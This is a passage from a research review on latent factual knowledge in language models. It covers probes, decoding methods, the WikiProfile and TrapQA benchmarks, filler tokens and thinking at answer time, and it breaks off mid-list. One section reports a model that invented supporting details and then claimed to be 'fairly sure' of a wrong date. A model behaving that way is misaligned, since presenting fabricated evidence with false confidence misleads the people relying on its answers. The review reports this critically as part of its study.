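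The official DoLa code did not work with Llama 3's form of attention, so Sun rewrote the method from its published description. Sun also reimplemented inference-time intervention. A mistake in either version could make a useful method look useless. For DoLa, however, Sun's result fits what Yu and colleagues found in a similar Llama model, whose early layers gave the method almost nothing to contrast.

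The 12-point chain-of-thought gain on TruthfulQA rests on one judge's scores for 200 questions. Other judges could not score the answers because Sun no longer has the texts. Self-critique gained 13 points with the 70B Llama model, but the records don't show which judge scored that run. If it was the usual judge, the model graded its own answers. The TriviaQA gain is less vulnerable to these problems because short factual answers leave a judge much less room for interpretation.

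## How many facts does a model store but fail to state?

Decoding methods have improved plain recall only slightly, either because models store few facts that they don't already state or because they store many that these methods can't reach. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, especially for the strongest models. Estimates for smaller models are less certain, because a model may pass some of the tests by recognising an answer it hadn't stored.

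### Ranking the answers to one question

K is the share of correct–wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate it by asking Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table lists two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. For the middle column, the model is given a proposed answer and outputs the probability that it is correct.

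| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo (correct) | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | .002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, though the margin is narrow, with "Volvo" at .080 and "BMW Group" at .065. The probe's K is perfect even though it gives each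 correct answer less than an even chance of being right, because K depends only on the order of the scores.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where the answers are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer by hand if it was missing. A separate model marked each candidate correct or incorrect, and its marks agreed with human marks more than 99% of the time.

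The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from .50 to .70 is a 40% gap. The models' own judgements of proposed answers were always the best output-based score, and they account for Llama's small gap. Llama often classified answers as correct when it was unlikely to write them, and this could be detected without access to its activations.

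### Answers missing from a thousand samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though no sample contained it. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of these missing answers are probably rarer than that. Methods that adjust logits are unlikely to recover them, because an answer this rare will often contain a token that the usual mask in contrastive decoding removes, or that is outside the seven tokens CoDec considers at each step.

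Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe for reranking, which means sampling many answers and returning the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
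| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's favourite sample | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite after adding the true answer | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to rerank sampled answers raised accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding, but by only 1.4 over taking the most probable sample. Adding the true answer to the samples when it was missing raised accuracy by another 8.3 points, to 32.0%. Reranking alone can't reach that figure because it can only return answers the model has sampled, and adding the missing ones requires the answer key. The 32.0% therefore measures how often the probe picks the true answer when it is available, and a usable method would first have to find that answer without the key.

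Drawing more samples would turn up answers this rare only slowly, and would also add wrong answers for the probe to rank lower. The probe also missed many correct answers already in the samples, since a perfect choice among them would have scored 44.3%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which neither the model nor the probe had any basis for ranking higher.

A large gap in K doesn't guarantee a large gain from reranking. Gemma had the widest gap of the three models but gained only 1 point over greedy decoding, while Llama had the narrowest and gained 3.3.

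### What the probe might be detecting

Ranking the right answer first takes less information than naming it. Picking one person out of the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits, while picking one out of 200 takes fewer than 8. The number of answers that the judge marked wrong suggests an average of more than 200 distinct wrong candidates for each spouse question. A random ranking would almost never put the true spouse first among so many, so luck can't explain the 9%. But a model that had stored only the spouse's nationality, period and profession might have much of the information needed to pick out the name without being able to produce it. The spouse's name would then pass the ranking test, although no decoding method could make the model state it. This matters less if the wrong candidates share those traits, as many probably do, since the model proposed them.

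The probe's training may also have helped it, even though it excluded the test facts. Every correct training answer was a greedy answer that exactly matched the reference text, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd wording. A probe could learn from this to prefer names in a standard form, which is the form of the true answers that the researchers added by hand. The study compares the probe with the model's output probabilities, but not with a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer.

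That comparison has changed the conclusion in other settings. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logic problems. Ten visible features of each answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested reranking on 39 questions, each with four sampled answers, some right and some wrong. A probe picked a correct answer 34 times, and a selector that used only features such as length and formatting did so 35 times. Short names offer fewer such clues than long answers, so the problem may be smaller in the *Inside-Out* experiment.

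Villuri and colleagues also question whether this information is really hidden from the model's output. They tested a 0.6B Qwen model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, so the model had evidently computed most of the answers. But the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" also ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. The model's bias towards "yes" was so strong that the gap never changed sign. Moving the cut-off by a single fitted amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to less than 1 point.

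Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They tested logic and maze problems, so they leave open how much information about stored facts reaches the logits. If most of it does, methods that adjust logits would have a lot of information to use. However, a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in K, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, and the *Inside-Out* probe still ranked answers better than the model's own judgements did.

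Other probes predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, and these may mostly detect how hard the question is. For *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes on a different model's activations often worked about as well as probes on the model's own, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where the models differed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts suggests that a model's activations do contain some information about its own recall that other models' activations lack. Question difficulty can't raise K, because K compares answers to the same question.

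*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) supports this more directly. Its probes still found a signal of correctness that carried over between datasets after the training answers were balanced to remove surface cues. But even a probe that doesn't rely on surface cues has an advantage over the model, because it has trained on labelled examples of the task. This complicates comparisons such as the one in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), where probes trained on the correct options scored higher than the models' own answers.

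### Facts that models complete but don't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon and colleagues avoid these problems by relying only on what models write. They introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and tested 13 models on it. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three members who came from the band Friends Again, and stops at "along with bassist". A model that usually continues with Bobby Paterson has stored the fact. It counts as recalling the fact directly only if it also answers all four ordinary questions correctly without thinking. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

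The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which gives the share of stored facts that the model recalled directly.

| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled directly | Stored but not recalled directly | Share of stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 47 |
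| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of late 2025, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking. When they thought before answering, they recalled more than half of the facts they had missed. GPT-4.1 stored as much as GPT-5 and recalled slightly more without thinking, so models that store a similar number of facts can differ in how easily they recall them.

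In Calderon and colleagues' results, storage failures fell from 85% in Gemma 3 1B to 23% in the 27B model, while the share of stored facts that the models recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%. These figures suggest that storage and recall both improve with size, although the researchers conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. The number of unrecalled facts grew because the larger models had stored so many more.

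The recall test is demanding, and its reversed questions account for much of the gap between stored and recalled facts. GPT-5 answered both forward questions for 83% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%. A test with only forward questions, which follow the direction used in Wikipedia, would therefore count about 17% of the stored facts as failures, roughly half the rate on the full test. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that failed the test failed only on the reversed questions. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

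Rare facts are also harder to recall. For facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least-viewed fifth, it stored 94.5% but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. Errors about obscure subjects can therefore look like storage failures when many are recall failures, at least in a model this strong. Gemma 3 4B, however, stored far fewer of the rare facts.

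### Could the passage give the answer away?

Calderon and colleagues screened strictly for guessable facts, rejecting about two thirds of the candidates. The 1B model passed only 14% of the time, which also suggests that the remaining answers weren't easy to guess. But a stronger model can infer more from the same passage, so Gemini 3 Pro may still have made informed guesses. Testing a model on facts that first appeared after its training ended would show how often it can guess.

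Guessing is unlikely to account for most of the gap. If a quarter of the facts counted as stored in Gemini 3 Pro were guesses, the model would have had to guess each name, date or number correctly more than half the time. Even when Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored only if practically every response was correct, the strongest models still stored nearly all the facts. The figures apply only to facts prominent enough to appear in the opening of a Wikipedia page. Developers are likely to include these pages in training, so models probably store a smaller share of more obscure facts.

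The evidence that models store facts in both directions is weaker. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. But a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is among the four choices. A model could also check each option against the fact in its forward direction, and so answer correctly without having stored the reverse.

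### Correct tokens just below the top

Another way to look for unstated facts, which takes less compute, is to check the tokens that a model ranks just below its first choice. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The top-ranked token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of the top five matched 57.9% of the time. They conclude that the model has much "submerged" knowledge that it fails to express.

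This is much weaker evidence of storage than the Wikipedia test, mainly because Tao and colleagues define a match loosely. They count a token if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Peter" would match "Paterson". The rule seems to inflate even the top-ranked score, since Llama 3 8B's ordinary accuracy on the same database was between 5% and 10%, depending on how popular the subjects were. The top-five figure is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed results for the same model range from 36.9% to 48.3%.

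Counting more tokens makes the scores implausibly high. Qwen2 1.5B correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions about the least popular subjects, yet at least one of its top 100 tokens matched the answer for about 71% of those subjects. Many of these matches would occur by chance, but Tao and colleagues did not measure how often the same tokens matched a randomly chosen wrong answer.

Even an exact match in the top five would mean only that the model had narrowed the answer down. If it had learned only five cities in Washington State, including Olympia, and gave them equal probability, Olympia would be in the top five, but the model would have no information about which one was the capital.

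Tao and colleagues also tested this more directly. Their prompt allowed the model to say "unsure", and they then blocked that reply and had the model continue from its next-best token. For the most popular subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B. Some refusals therefore concealed correct answers, especially in the larger model. But the 8B model's gain of under 4 points was far smaller than the 40-point difference between the top-one and top-five scores. Blocking "unsure" will also have turned many refusals into wrong answers.

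### Facts that a model can state but doesn't use

A model can also state each fact it needs and still get a question wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the TrapQA benchmark, whose main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both people, adds one detail that rules out one of them, and asks which person it describes. In a simple illustration, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". It may still pick Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

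Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew how the deciding detail applied to each scientist. The table gives error rates for each model at its lower thinking setting, except for DeepSeek, where it gives them for the version without reasoning. For the last column, the prompt included profiles of both scientists.

| Model | All questions (%) | Questions where both facts were known (%) | All questions, with profiles (%) |
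|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 3.4 |

More than half of each model's errors in the first column came from questions where it had answered both fact checks correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions. But the pattern appears in all four model families. It also resembles the failures on two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied with back-patching. With more thinking, the error rate when both facts were known fell to 2.6% for Claude and 6.0% for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for Gemini.

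The profiles nearly eliminated the errors, so the models could compare two scientists when given the facts. Their errors came from failing to recall the deciding fact while answering a different question. WikiProfile and *Inside-Out* would miss this kind of failure because they test one fact at a time.

Probes may not help much here either. Hu and colleagues tested three detectors that read activations on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the detectors identified the wrong one only 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles was correct 99% of the time.

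## Can extra computation at answer time recover those facts?

Thinking before answering recovers many facts that a model stores but fails to state. On plain recall, it has usually produced larger gains than contrastive decoding or steering. The gains come partly from the extra computation and partly from related facts the model writes while thinking. Most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred tokens, and longer thinking often adds more wrong answers than right ones.

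### The same weights with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without thinking. Both modes use the same weights, so both draw on the same stored facts. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers in each mode to each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

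They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of 100 samples are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the 100 are all wrong.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both benchmarks, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Breaking questions into steps can't explain much of this gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions ask for a single fact. The more complex questions did not benefit detectably more, although there were few of them.

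The value of k matters because thinking could either make a fairly likely answer more likely or produce an answer that the model would otherwise almost never give. This table uses invented probabilities to show the difference.

| Chance that one sample is correct | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 20% | 5% → 20% | 99% → 100% |
| Rises from 0.01% to 5% | 0.01% → 5% | 1% → 99% |

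In the first row, the gap almost disappears at k = 100 because 100 tries are enough to find the answer in either mode. In the second row, the gap grows. A gap that persists at high k therefore suggests that thinking made some answers reachable in practice.

The absence of a correct answer from 100 samples doesn't show that the model can't reach it without thinking. An answer with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models can reach answers that sampling missed. The researchers drew 128 samples per question from three tuned models, then trained the models to answer without thinking, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Some test questions from Natural Questions had no correct answer among the 128 samples. After training on other facts,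 the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly under greedy decoding. The original models also nearly caught up with the trained ones when allowed 256 samples. With thousands of samples, the gap between thinking and not thinking might narrow too.

Different sampling settings may account for part of Qwen3-32B's near-doubling. Following the developers' recommendations, Gekhman and colleagues sampled its direct answers from the most likely tokens covering 80% of the probability, and raised the limit to 95% for thinking. The lower limit makes some correct answers impossible to sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes, so its results are better evidence.

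### Thinking without content

Gekhman and colleagues next tested whether the content of the thinking matters. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised single-sample accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real thinking scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so the filler produced well over half of the gain from real thinking. However, filler of any length fell short of real thinking on a combined measure that gives more weight to high k.

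Some of the filler's benefit could come from the thinking mode, since the model may have had more training on answers that follow thinking. A control that included "Let me think." only once kept the thinking mode but added almost no computation. Repeating the sentence consistently worked better. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model correctly answered 2018 with the long filler but gave a wrong year with the single sentence. On SimpleQA Verified, longer filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined.

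Filler can help because each token passes through the network's layers and produces activations that later tokens can read. Fixed filler adds parallel work at each layer but no depth, because the longest route from the question to the answer still goes through each layer once. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless describe this mechanism as a way around the network's limited depth. Real thinking does add depth, because each token the model writes is fed back in at the first layer and carries some of the result of a full pass. It could therefore help when a fact becomes available too late in the network, the problem that back-patching addresses.

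*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute over filler tokens such as dots or counting sequences. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. The researchers could read intermediate values from the activations at the filler tokens. Copying these activations from one question into another that required a different fact raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, which shows that the model was using what it had computed there.

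These tasks test whether a model can use facts as well as recall them. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two recalled numbers, both numbers were present in its activations but their sum was not. So the evidence that filler helps retrieval itself comes mainly from the Gemini experiment.

The effect doesn't seem to require training to think, because neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 was trained to do so with reinforcement learning. But the effect isn't universal. Brauer and colleagues found that a 480B Qwen 3 model gained slightly on one task and not at all on addition. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding 64 line breaks lowered a 13B OLMo 2 model's score on ARC, the school-science test, for most of pretraining. The line breaks began to help only near the end, and after instruction tuning they raised the score by about 1 point.

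### Thinking as a source of related facts

When Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks about these questions, it tends to list candidate answers, recall related facts or plan a web search that it can't run. It rarely works through a chain of logic. It gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking first, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

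Gekhman and colleagues tested whether such facts help recall in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the factual statements from the thinking, with instructions to add nothing.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It checked the list once against the correct answer and once against the answer the model had given.
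4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with the remaining list in its prompt and thinking switched off.

The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse, so extra tokens alone don't explain the effect. Given the list of other kings without the statement about the tenth, the model again named Birendra, whereas with meaningless text it named the seventh king. In another version, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with the list, which worked as well as full thinking on EntityQuestions.

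The third step matters most, because a leaked answer would make the test trivial. It removes only statements that link the answer to the question, so the answer's name can remain elsewhere in the list. In a stricter version, Gekhman and colleagues removed every statement that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but they still helped considerably more than meaningless text did.

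Subtler leaks are harder to rule out. A model that has already reached an answer may write down facts that point to the answer without naming it. This would weaken the claim that related facts trigger recall, but the answer still wouldn't have come from outside the model, because the model generated the hints itself.

Related facts can also mislead. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each statement extracted from the model's thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every extracted fact was correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

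Much of that difference could arise because models generate both false facts and wrong answers more often on hard questions. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. Answers that followed false facts were still correct less often, but the gap was much smaller. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model may compute a wrong answer first and then generate false details to support it.

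Choosing among samples can reduce the harm. Picking at random from all the thinking samples gave an expected accuracy of 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified. Keeping only samples that recalled some facts raised it to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same filters raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. The first filter uses only the model's own output, but the second brings in outside information through web search, and a system that can search for every supporting fact could also search for the answer.

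### What thinking recovers on WikiProfile

Unlike *Thinking to Recall*, Calderon and colleagues test separately whether each fact was stored, by having models complete the Wikipedia passage that contains it. The table shows what percentage of the facts that each model failed to recall directly became known with thinking. These percentages are calculated from the shares of facts that Calderon and colleagues report for each category.

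| Model | How it thinks | Stored facts recovered (%) | Facts not found to be stored, but answered with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Trained | 64 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Trained | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | Trained | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained | 42 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 34 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 21 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 11 | 1 |

Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those not found to be stored. The recall test has four questions per fact and ignores responses that decline to answer, so a greater willingness to guess is a less likely explanation than it would be on an ordinary benchmark. The figures leave out facts that a model recalled directly but failed to recall after thinking, so the net gain is somewhat smaller.

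Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Among stored facts, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 11 points for the most-viewed fifth. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on forward ones, cutting the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Thinking could also improve results just by making answers more varied, since eight different guesses are more likely to include a correct one than eight identical guesses. But variety alone would not make a model give the correct answer more consistently. With thinking, the models trained to think more often gave the correct answer in most or all of their eight samples. When the Gemma models were prompted to reason first, they gave at least one correct answer more often but were consistently correct less often. This suggests that variety accounts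 for much of the Gemma models' gain.

### Facts that thinking finds but the storage test misses

For the strongest models, the last column represents very few facts, about six for Gemini 3 Pro (16%) and about seventeen for GPT-5 (17%). GPT-5 mini had nearly 70, so it is a better case to study. The possible explanations, as noted earlier, are inference, guessing and missed storage.

As an example of inference, Calderon and colleagues describe a model that hasn't stored where Oasis played their first gig. It could still infer the correct answer from other facts it has stored, namely that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for early gigs by new bands.

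The Boardwalk example is already partly a guess, because Manchester had other clubs. Chance is unlikely to produce enough correct answers to all four questions, but an educated guess could if the model makes the same one each time.

The test could miss stored facts in two ways. A model fails if it completes the passage correctly in three of eight attempts, even though it would rarely produce an obscure name that often by chance. The test also doesn't let the model think first, so it can miss facts that take more computation to recall, even with the passage as a cue.

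Missed storage seems the most likely explanation for the strongest models, which stored nearly all the other facts in the benchmark. For GPT-5 mini, inference and guessing could matter more. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model derives the answer from other facts in its thinking or simply states it, though a written derivation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

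The same uncertainty affects the first group to a lesser extent. A model that has stored a fact has usually stored related facts, so it is also better able to infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but consider recall the simpler explanation because each question asks for a single fact.

### Is thinking a decoding fix?

Thinking counts as a decoding-time intervention because the weights stay fixed and no document or second model supplies the answer. If a model recalls a fact with thinking but not without it, the model had already learned the information during pretraining or tuning. But developers trained most of these models to think, and part of the benefit may depend on that training.

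The evidence on this is mixed. In the WikiProfile results, the prompted models gained less than the trained ones, but the two groups also differ in size and training data. In Sun's controlled study, a chain-of-thought prompt raised TriviaQA scores for models not specially trained to think. Training a model to think might also weaken its direct answers, which would exaggerate the benefit of switching thinking on. GPT-4.1 recalled slightly more stored facts directly than GPT-5 did, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

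*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tests whether models can learn to reason better when recalling facts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model trained to think before answering, answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without thinking and 60.1% with its usual thinking. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score to 61.2%. That addition did not help the model on competition mathematics, which suggests that earlier training had prepared it better for mathematics than for recall.

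The researchers then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without directly guiding the thinking. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's extracted answer contained a correct one. HotpotQA questions require more than one fact.

| Test | Before | After tuning on its own correct thinking | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
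| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gain was largest on TriviaQA, the benchmark used for training, and was not statistically significant on SimpleQA. Some of the TriviaQA gain may therefore be specific to that dataset. Exact matches rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but mostly because more answers were in the expected form.

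The trained model's thinking wasn't clearly better. On TriviaQA, its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and when the model corrected an earlier mistake, it often just stated the right answer sooner. For example, before training it hesitated for several lines and then attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an invented author, but after training it named Rudyard Kipling immediately.

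This pattern suggests that training made correct answers more probable without teaching the model a better way to search its memory. Results from Yang and colleagues support that explanation, because their models improved without generating any reasoning before answering. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, but did not improve on SimpleQA. The researchers removed test questions about facts that were also in the training set, so the training labels did not supply the answers. Voting among 32 samples from the original models helped only slightly, and chain-of-thought prompting helped less than the training did.

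Part of this gain may come from grading errors. In a check of 200 answers, the judge model agreed with human graders 89% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. It never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, so all its errors were correct answers marked wrong. If the sample is representative, the drop in these errors could account for about 6 points of the average gain of about 10 points across TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third benchmark.

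### When thinking produces more wrong answers

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) offers the strongest contrary evidence. It also compares some models with thinking on and off. The table gives results on 800 SimpleQA questions, with thinking at its lowest setting. The last column shows how often the model was right when it answered.

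| Model | Correct (%), off → on | Wrong (%), off → on | Correct among attempted (%), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |

GPT-5 showed the clearest improvement in recall, with twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave many more correct answers, but mainly because it attempted more questions. Qwen3-8B became much less likely to answer and recalled no additional facts. Thinking can therefore make a model either more or less likely to attempt an answer. More attempts may also have contributed to Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain in the *Thinking to Recall* experiments.

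Thinking for longer helped much less than thinking at all. Across three benchmarks, most of the 14 models tested showed no consistent gain in accuracy as they thought for longer. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed when it used more than eight times as many thinking tokens. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b.

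Most of the new errors, including 95% of those for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, came from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. In one example, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Recalling related facts can be useful, but here the model used details it had made up as evidence.

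Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's thinking at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the model's thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answers probably appeared after more text than at low effort. But the model also did a larger share of its thinking after first naming a wrong answer.

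Sampling 15 answers and voting, instead of sampling one, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA by about 4 points but barely improved most of the other models. Every model tested gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because voting replaced them with "I don't know".

These results are compatible with the recovery Calderon and colleagues measured. If a modest amount of thinking recovers most of the facts within reach, more thinking can recover only a few more. Zhao and colleagues explain the limited gains with the same information bound as before, but the bound doesn't predict how much thinking is enough or explain why models become more likely to guess.

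Even at its low setting, GPT-5 averaged 477 thinking tokens per SimpleQA question, when the answer itself might take fewer than ten. Selecting among many samples multiplies that computation. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled most of the WikiProfile facts, so thinking about every question would often be unnecessary. To think only when necessary, a model would have to recognise when its direct answer is likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues instead trained direct recall, which avoids the extra computation at answer time but changes the weights, so it isn't a decoding fix.

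## When should one scale pretraining, add retrieval, or change decoding?

The best remedy for a factual error depends on whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. Changing decoding can bring out only facts the model has stored, while more pretraining can store new ones. Retrieval, which finds documents and puts them in the prompt, can help in both cases, so it is usually the safest choice when a suitable document exists. Improving recall helps most in strong models, which store nearly everything about well-documented subjects but often fail to state it.

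### Five ways to ask the same question

Suppose a museum finds that its chatbot often gets facts about painters wrong. The staff can put each missed question to the model in five ways:

1. Ask it plainly, with thinking switched off.
2. Ask it again with thinking switched on.
3. Offer four possible answers.
4. Show the text in which the fact probably appeared during training, cut off just before the answer.
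5. Show a document that states the answer.

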